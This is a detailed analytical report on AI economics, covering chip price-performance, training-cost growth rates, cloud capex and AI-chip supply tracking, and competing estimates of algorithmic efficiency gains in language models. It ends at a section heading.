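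Price-performance has grown at a fitted rate of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but hardly any of the twelve quarters were close to that average. Until mid-2024 it rose only 6% a year, because most of the money went on the H100 and the closely related H200, whose price fell slowly. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By the end of 2025 the newest Blackwell chip, the GB300, provided 2.3 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100.

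With so few generations, the rate depends on where the measurement starts and stops. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year. A developer's saving also depends on when it buys. Applying the rate of 49% a year to the 18 months before Blackwell would have predicted a gain of 82%, but the actual gain was about 9%.

The measure is an imperfect guide to training costs. It includes only the chip's price, and for Llama 3.1, adding the server and network doubled that price. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

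Old chips lose value faster when new ones improve faster, so the assumed growth rate of price-performance affects the amortised hardware cost. For Llama 3.1, assuming growth of 49% a year instead of 38% (0.14 orders of magnitude) would raise that cost from $46.5 million to about $52 million. The increase is small because the chips would be worth less when training began, which partly offsets the larger share of their value they would lose during the run.

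### Why 2.4× became 3.5×

Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. Multiplied by the gain in price-performance, that rate matches the growth in compute. The 2024 rate of 2.4× fits less well, because multiplying it by a price-performance gain of 1.49× gives only 3.6×, below the interval of 4× to 6× for compute growth.

The dashboard gives no method for the 3.5× figure and no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that the two rates cover different models and years. The 2024 sample begins in late 2015 and includes systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, whereas the dashboard's compute series covers only language models since 2020. The costs already quoted suggest that language model costs did rise faster. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, or 3.0× a year. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the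 cost of the final run rose 2.9× a year.

Google's chips may account for some of the remaining difference. The costs of these chips are estimates, and when Cottier and colleagues left out the models trained on them, the estimated growth rate rose from 2.4× to 3.0× a year, with an interval of 2.4× to 3.7×. That interval includes 3.5×, though the individual models suggest a rate nearer 3×.

The multiplication can't show which rate of cost growth is right, because any rate between 2.7× and 4.0× a year, multiplied by 1.49×, falls inside the interval for compute. It is also not an independent check if Epoch AI obtained the 3.5× by dividing the growth in compute by a figure for price-performance, since the two sides would then have to agree. A forecaster could reasonably use 3× to 3.5× for language models, and should keep 2.4× for the broader group of models since 2016.

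### What the headline figures leave out

The best-known cost figure in AI is probably the $5.6 million for training DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its technical report said plainly that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the price of building a leading model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

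Training costs should be compared using the same method for both models. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run cost $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, or about one-eleventh as much. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between $5.6 million and a company's annual budget.

Financial disclosures show how much of a developer's spending on research compute falls outside the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before going public. It compares each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

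| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder was spent on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its training cost comes from a video model whose compute is largely a guess. Excluding that model's family from the final runs lowers the share to about 12%.

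These shares are much lower than the 2024 development model would suggest, since its median factor of 2.2 means that the final run takes about 45% of the compute. Part of the difference is scope, because Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers ran. The wider count is better for estimating the cost of staying competitive, because a developer also has to pay for the ideas that fail. If DeepSeek's final runs took a share similar to those in the table, $5.6 million of training would correspond to roughly $25–58 million of research compute, excluding salaries.

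Companies also pay for compute to serve users. Epoch AI, using press reports of Anthropic's projections for 2025, puts the company's compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and related research and $2.7 billion for running models, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. If Anthropic's final training runs took 10–23% of its research compute, as at the other three companies, they accounted for about 6–14% of its total compute spending.

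Denain and Wu point out that a company following the leaders can avoid some of this expense by learning from publications, training on the output of leading models, or simply knowing that a result is possible. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to tell how much followers save. Still, a cheap final run can reflect how much others have already spent finding out what works.

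## Tracking investment and the supply of AI chips

Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on computing, so the cost of a single model is a poor guide to total investment in AI. Analysts track the total through four data series, each incomplete in a different way.

| Series | What it covers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capex | Data centres, servers and other long-lived assets | Includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out smaller buyers |
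| Chip sales | AI chips delivered, converted into a common unit of computing power | Leaves out servers and buildings, and includes chips that are not running yet |
| AI companies' compute spending | What developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay to train and run models | Leaves out everyone else, and is often not public |
| AI revenue | What customers pay for AI | Reflects demand, which can run far behind or ahead of investment |

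### Capital spending by cloud companies

The market-research firm TrendForce publishes the most widely quoted total for cloud providers' capital spending. On 14 October 2026, it forecast that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would together spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

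Both figures are forecasts, and company filings are a better source for money already spent. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026), which carries an analysis by the financial weekly Barron's, puts the capex of the five American companies at $330 billion in the first half of 2026. Analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. Together these make $799 billion, which leaves about $160 billion of TrendForce's total for the four Chinese companies and for any increases since August. Microsoft's financial year begins in July and Oracle's in June, so an estimate for "fiscal 2027" can include months in 2026.

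Some capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon builds warehouses with it, and cloud companies still buy ordinary servers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money also goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

TrendForce's own numbers give a rough idea of AI's share of the nine companies' capex. It values the AI servers sold worldwide in 2026 at $479 billion, equal to half of that capex. AI servers also need buildings, cooling and power, and Epoch AI puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. At that ratio, $479 billion of servers would go with about $800 billion of AI spending, or five-sixths of the nine companies' capex. This is a loose upper estimate, because the total cost of ownership includes running costs and other companies bought some of the servers.

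### From Nvidia's accounts to computing capacity

Chip sales are closer to what a developer can train with. Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works the numbers out from their accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure for Nvidia, the largest seller:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing, which excludes gaming chips and networking equipment. It rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025.
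2. Divide that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, estimated from press and analysts' reports. This gives the number of chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the model's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, relative to an H100. This gives H100-equivalents.

The last step matters a great deal, as two quarters from the chip-by-chip table that Epoch AI publishes illustrate:

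| Nvidia's AI chips | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | −3% |
| Value at average prices | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | +71% |
| H100-equivalents | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9× |
| Value per H100-equivalent | $27,700 | $16,600 | −40% |

The supply of computing power kept growing even though the number of chips sold stalled, because buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and costs $37,000 to $43,000, against $25,000 for an H100. The earlier chip count also included many weaker chips: a quarter were H20s, a slowed-down model for China that counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Excluding H20s, the value per H100-equivalent fell by 34%.

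Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. These figures are a good check on Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, close to the disclosed number, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low.

The supply of chips from the other makers is harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's remarks to investors, and the price from production costs plus an assumed profit margin. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that assumed a faster switch to advanced TPUs, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their computing capacity by 36%. Epoch AI has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's chips. The upper end of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals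 is about twice the lower end, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

An H100-equivalent also measures theoretical peak speed, which doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Running a model for users depends heavily on both. A November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×.

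### New capacity and installed capacity

Chip sales measure additions to computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. In the chip table, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Hints that growth has slowed further since 2024 are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

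An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3× a year since 2022, is also a growth rate for new capacity, because Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales. Epoch AI's headline calls it growth in total available capacity, which can be mistaken for all the chips in service. The figure is higher than 2.5× because it includes 2023, when new capacity grew 6×. One year at 6× and two at 2.5× multiply to 37.5×, or 3.3× a year.

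Installed capacity is the running total of sales, less any chips that have been retired. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a newsletter from Epoch AI (2026), puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The total had tripled in a year, which implies the following:

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2024 | 6.7 million |
| Sold in 2025 | 13.3 million |
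| Total at the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 if sales grow 2.5× | 53 million (2.7× in the year) |
| Total at the end of 2026 if sales do not grow | 33 million (1.7× in the year) |

The last row shows why it is useful to track sales and installed capacity separately. If sales did not grow for a year, installed capacity would still rise by two-thirds, so a forecaster watching only installed capacity would be late to notice that investment had stalled.

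There is no reliable growth rate for installed capacity since 2022. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to 0.28 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2022 and 20 million three years later, which implies growth of 4.1× a year. This overstates the growth rate because the count begins in 2022 and omits older chips, making the starting total too small. The true rate may well be near 3.3× a year, but the published fit does not establish it.

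Some of the chips sold are not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

### Separating volume from price

In 2025 the largest cloud companies raised capex by about 70%, and new computing capacity grew 2.7×, so new capacity per dollar of capex rose about 59%. TrendForce estimates that capex is growing 106% in 2026. If new capacity grows 2.5×, new capacity per dollar will rise only 21%.

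Higher component prices explain part of the rise in capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% during 2026. According to TrendForce (2026), Microsoft raised its capex outlook to $190 billion, about 130% more than the year before, and roughly $25 billion of that total came from higher component costs.

- The previous year's capex was $190 billion ÷ 2.3 ≈ $83 billion.
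- Without the higher costs, the new figure would be $190 billion − $25 billion = $165 billion.
- Growth without the higher costs is $165 billion ÷ $83 billion ≈ 2.0, or 100%.

TrendForce expects the value of AI servers sold to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped grows almost 36%. This implies that the average AI server will cost 41% more (1.92 / 1.36 = 1.41). At least some of that increase reflects more powerful servers. Real growth would be 36% if the whole price increase were inflation, and 92% if buyers got full value for every extra dollar. It could be higher still if servers improve faster than their prices rise.

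In its latest capex revision, in October, TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, citing more expensive servers, higher quotes for scarce parts, and suppliers who want payment in advance. None of these reasons involves buying more computers, and advance payments only bring spending forward without raising the final bill. On a 2026 base of $957 billion, the extra ten points are worth about $96 billion. The 2027 total rose by more than that from the $1.3 trillion forecast in August, because TrendForce also raised its estimate for 2026.

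Price has contributed less to revenue growth for some sellers. Dell's AI server revenue doubled in the year to its July 2026 quarter, and the company told the US securities regulator that this was mainly because it sold more units.

TrendForce's estimate that memory will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027 looks too high to use. On its August capex forecast of $1.3 trillion, 68% is $884 billion. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecasts that sales of all memory, including memory for phones and laptops, will pass $1 trillion in 2027. Unless the market turns out much larger than that, a handful of cloud companies would be buying most of the world's memory.

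### What AI companies spend and earn

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about 92 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

Spending can grow more slowly than the capacity it pays for. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, growing about 3× a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

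A developer's spending on compute can also grow faster than the total supply. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. The deal raises Anthropic's compute spending sharply, but much of the capacity already existed and only moved from xAI to Anthropic. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so higher prices account for part of any developer's increase in spending.

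Epoch AI estimates that these two companies together used 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, openly available models and social media recommendation systems.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so it is higher than what a fast-growing company collected over the past twelve months. The two companies' figures are also not quite comparable, because when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

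### Double counting

If Amazon buys an Nvidia chip for $43,000 and rents it to Anthropic, Nvidia books the $43,000 as revenue, and Amazon records it as capex, along with the cost of the server around the chip. Anthropic then pays rent on the chip for years, partly with money from its own customers. Adding together Nvidia's revenue, Amazon's capex, Anthropic's compute spending and Anthropic's revenue would therefore count this one chip four times.

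The solution is to use one data series for each question: capex for total investment, chip sales for computing capacity, and developers' spending for who is using that capacity.

Capacity figures need the same care. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 but rented some of it to Anthropic, so adding owners' and users' totals together would count some chips twice. It is sometimes unclear which user to assign chips to. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and counting the chips it uses for this as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's capacity by around 25%. However, OpenAI does not control those chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that it has received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026.

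### Announced, ordered and running

Press releases about data centres often give the full planned cost of a project that will take years and may never be finished. Orders are firmer but still run well ahead of deliveries. In the quarter to 31 July 2026, Dell took $60.9 billion in orders for AI servers and recorded $16.4 billion in revenue from them, so treating orders as supply would have given a figure 3.7 times too high. Dell still had $95 billion of orders to fill.

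Epoch AI studies satellite images and building permits to find out what companies have actually built. Its *AI data centers* page reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The largest working site had a capacity of 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled about every seven months.

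### How badly analysts forecast capex

Barron's compared analysts' first estimates of capex for the 2027 financial year with their estimates in August 2026:

| Company | Upward revision |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |
| Average | 183% |

Over the past decade the average revision was 33%. Analysts' estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The 183% is a simple average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon. It measures the change in analysts' forecasts for 2027, and actual spending that year is not yet known. Some of the increase reflects higher memory prices. Even so, all five revisions were upward, and each was that company's largest in at least ten years.

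TrendForce's forecasts were also poor. Its press release titles show how its forecast for 2026 rose: *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* in October 2025, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* in November, and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* the following February. The forecast reached $830 billion by May and $957 billion by October. The last two figures include ByteDance and the earlier ones don't, but that probably explains only about $40 billion of the rise.

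In October 2025, TrendForce expected capex to reach $420 billion in 2025, up 61%, and $520 billion in 2026, up only 24%. The 2026 forecast was too low partly because TrendForce assumed that growth would slow abruptly. Another 61% increase would have brought capex to $676 billion, which is much closer to the latest estimate but still far below it.

None of these forecasts came with probabilities, so none of the misses is a surprise in the strict sense. But the forecasts were all too low, and errors in the same direction are a sign of poor forecasting. The popular account is therefore partly right about capital, since forecasters did underestimate how fast an input would grow. But they missed an acceleration, not steady exponential growth. Capex growth rose from around 60–70% in 2025 to about 106% in 2026, so a forecast that extended the trend would also have been too low.

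## Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer the third input, the efficiency of training methods, from how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Their estimates of the efficiency gain range from under 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is error, and some arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

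### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old training method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f. The number f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A new method that needs half the compute has a gain of 2.

The loss formula used earlier to compare Gopher and Chinchilla gives an example. Gopher took about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP and had a calculated loss of 1.9996. A developer who split the compute between size and data as Chinchilla's did could reach the same loss with 45.7 billion parameters and 914 billion tokens:

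6 × (4.57 × 10¹⁰) × (9.14 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The better split therefore gives a gain of 5.0 / 2.5 = 2. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain at 2× to 4× for frontier models, depending on their size.

A gain of f between two methods t years apart is a yearly gain of f^(1/t). Some researchers instead report a halving time, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half. A halving time of 8 months means a yearly gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8×.

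Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress, because outsiders can see only that a newer model got more out of its compute. Most also assume that f is the same for small and large training runs, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which f grew with compute.

### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure f is by experiment. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained popular image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the record-setting network of 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, an average efficiency gain of 44^(1/7), or about 1.7×, a year.

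The researchers ran the training themselves, so they did not have to guess how much compute it used. Every model also learned from the same collection of photographs, so better data can't explain the gain. But the figure covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that no leading developer was still aiming for by 2019. Efficiency improved much faster in translation. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer (the design behind most current language models) matched a 2014 model at translating English into French with 61× less compute, a gain of about 3.9× a year.

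Repeating the exercise with the largest language models would cost a fortune, so most researchers work from records of models that already exist.

### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they had the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on standard sets of text, mostly Wikipedia articles. They then changed the scaling law so that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

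L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If b were 0.7, one token would have the same effect as two tokens a year earlier, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the combined rate a + b, and its halving time is 0.69/(a + b) years. Fitting the formula means finding the values of a and b that best explain why newer models have lower losses than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

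The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. Most versions dropped E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. In the paper published at NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues conclude that the compute requirement halved about every 8 months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), or 2.8× a year (1.5× to 64×). The published interval replaces the preprint's much narrower one of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applies a similar method to image recognition and finds a halving time of 9 months, or 2.5× a year, faster than the 1.7× from retraining.

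The main difficulty in the fit is separating the effects of better design and larger size, because newer models usually have both. The headline rate implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000× in their data. When they compared two older models with later ones that matched their performance, the halving times were about 12 and 17 months, or 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Their estimate also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

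### When laboratories differ

The formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. In reality some have better methods than others, and a developer chooses how much compute to use knowing roughly how good its methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can push the fitted rate in either direction:

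- If developers with better methods also do the largest training runs, some of the benefit of their methods looks like a benefit of scale. The fitted rate of algorithmic progress is then too low.
- If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more resources, scale looks less useful than it is. More of the improvement over the years then seems to come from better methods, and the fitted rate is too high.

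Whitfill suspects the second case because of the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues calculate the growth rate of data efficiency by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so a β nine times too small makes that rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be 72 months instead of 8, and progress would be 1.1× a year.

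Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes and an assumed true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's methods and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Even a moderate correlation can therefore cause a large error, though the size of the error depends on how widely developers' methods are assumed to vary.

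Anson Ho, a lead author of the criticised paper, largely accepts the point. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, he calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes efficiency improves several-fold each year, mainly because other methods of measuring it also give fast rates.

### The cheapest model at each level

One of those methods uses no scaling law at all:

1. Choose a benchmark score.
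2. List the models that reached it, in order of release.
3. Keep the first one, and then each later model that used less training compute than any before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against time. The slope gives the rate.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher takes compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The median rate across score levels is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusts most is about 60×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, these rates include improvements from post-training.

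Scher checks the result against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the calculation is easy to reproduce:

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Parameters active per token | 72.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

Before post-training, Qwen3 scored about the same as its predecessor with one-eleventh of the training compute. That is an 11-fold gain in roughly seven and a half months, or about 46× per year (11^(12/7.5)). After post-training as a reasoning model, Qwen3 was clearly better than its predecessor, so the gain at equal ability would be larger. But it also wrote much longer answers and so took more compute to run, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

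Two models released close together give an unreliable estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Training methods did not improve fivefold in a month, and it is more likely that xAI used more compute than a more efficient developer would have needed.

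The same problem affects some of Scher's lines. At one score level the rate is 30,000× a year, partly because Grok 3 was the first model to reach it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. This makes the median more trustworthy than the average. The rates are probably also too high because the index includes recent benchmarks that developers of older models could not have prepared for, and newer models may have been trained with those tests in mind.

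### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's rate measures *catch-up*, which is how quickly the compute needed for an already-reached level of ability falls. It does not measure progress at the frontier, which is how much more capable a model the developer with the most compute can build because its methods have improved.

Catch-up can be faster because followers can build on the leader's work. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. This greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it does little to advance the frontier because the larger model has to exist already.

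Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure at the frontier. The ideal experiment would be to train a model with old methods and enough extra compute to match the best current model, but nobody has a reason to pay for that, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

A forecaster who wants to know how soon smaller companies could match today's best model needs the catch-up rate. Llama 3.1 405B cost about $50 million to train by the amortised method. If the catch-up rate is 16× a year, matching it a year later would cost around $3 million, even without cheaper chips. At 3× a year, it would cost $17 million. Effective compute describes what the leading developers can achieve, so the frontier rate is the right one for calculating it. Using the catch-up rate would probably exaggerate their progress.

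### Using a combined benchmark score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to measure progress among the most capable models. They combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and assume that the score depends on training compute as follows:

score = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate takes four steps:

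1. Find k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and their average k is 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b for every other model.
3. Measure how fast b rose among models that were the most capable at their release. The answer is 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the rise into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9, or about 6× a year.

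This partly answers Whitfill's objection. Differences between developers cannot distort k, because it comes from comparisons within a family, but they can still distort the growth of b, because different developers lead at different times.

The larger problem is that k is estimated from 12 models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20×. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×.

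### Working back from prices

Prices are easier to find than training compute, and they should fall when models become more efficient. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Multiply the tokens that each model used by the price per token. This gives the cost of running the whole test.
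2. Drop any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the rest, the cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year.
3. Keep only models with openly available weights. Any company can host these, so competition should hold their price close to the cost of the computing. Their cost fell 4.6× a year.
4. Remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which Gundlach and colleagues take to be a 30% fall in cost each year: 4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2× a year.

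The 90% interval is 1.5× to 6.8×. A test of competition mathematics gives almost the same central estimate, 3.3×. Using Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for hardware price-performance gains would lower the first central estimate only to 3.1×.

Dropping the poor-value models in step 2 matters much more. With every open model included, the cost fell only 1.2× a year, less than the improvement in hardware. The 3.2× figure therefore describes the best-value models, not the typical model. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the best-value models are the right group to study, because developers of the others may have been aiming for something else, such as speed.

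David Roodman and Luke Emberson give a newer, higher estimate in a report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They find that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years, which compounds to about 13× a year, or (1/0.53)⁴. This is the total fall in cost, so it is not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2×. Dividing by 1.49 to account for better hardware leaves between 8× and 9×, which may still include cuts in sellers' profit margins.

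All these figures measure the cost of running a model, which can fall without any saving in training. A smaller model trained on more text, for example, is cheaper to run but can take just as much compute to train. Reasoning models, by contrast, get more ability from the same pre-training but use more compute to answer. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the fall in cost may not carry over to ordinary use.

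### Choosing a rate

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 30,000× across score levels |
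| Gundlach and colleagues | Running costs, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |

The ranges are not equivalent. Some are statistical intervals, while MIRI's is simply the spread of results across the score levels.

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 is that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because it covers post-training as well as pre-training. He supports it by noting that different methods roughly agree, and by citing individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU. Ho estimates that this improvement amounts to 2× to 5× a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models.

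The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates use Epoch AI's compute figures and all except the retraining experiments compare models from different developers. Whitfill's objection applies to some degree to each of those comparisons. Still, a true rate close to 1× a year would be hard to reconcile with pairs like the two Qwen models, where one company matched its own earlier model with a small fraction of the compute.

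*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four published estimates to reach a much lower figure of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Much of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Tadepalli estimates how much more work a fixed stock of chips can do when running AI models, so he relies mainly on Gundlach and colleagues' price data. He also includes an estimate that leaves out every improvement whose benefit grows with scale, which lowers the average.

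For pre-training alone, about 3× a year is a reasonable central estimate of efficiency gains. For all of training since 2023, Ho's 10× is a better starting point, provided that the forecaster also uses its interval of 2× to 50×. Over three years, that interval implies that efficiency grows by a factor of between 8 and 125,000. Training compute, at 4× to 6× a year, would grow by a factor of only 64 to 216 over the same period. Most of the uncertainty in any estimate of effective compute therefore comes from efficiency.

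## Finding out where the efficiency gains come from

In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that training becomes 10× more efficient every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) would be nearly a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019). Ho admits that this seems crazy, because the two designs look rather similar. Both are transformers, and it is hard to see how DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts, different forms of attention and different way of marking token order could account for a millionfold gain.

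### Taking a modern model apart

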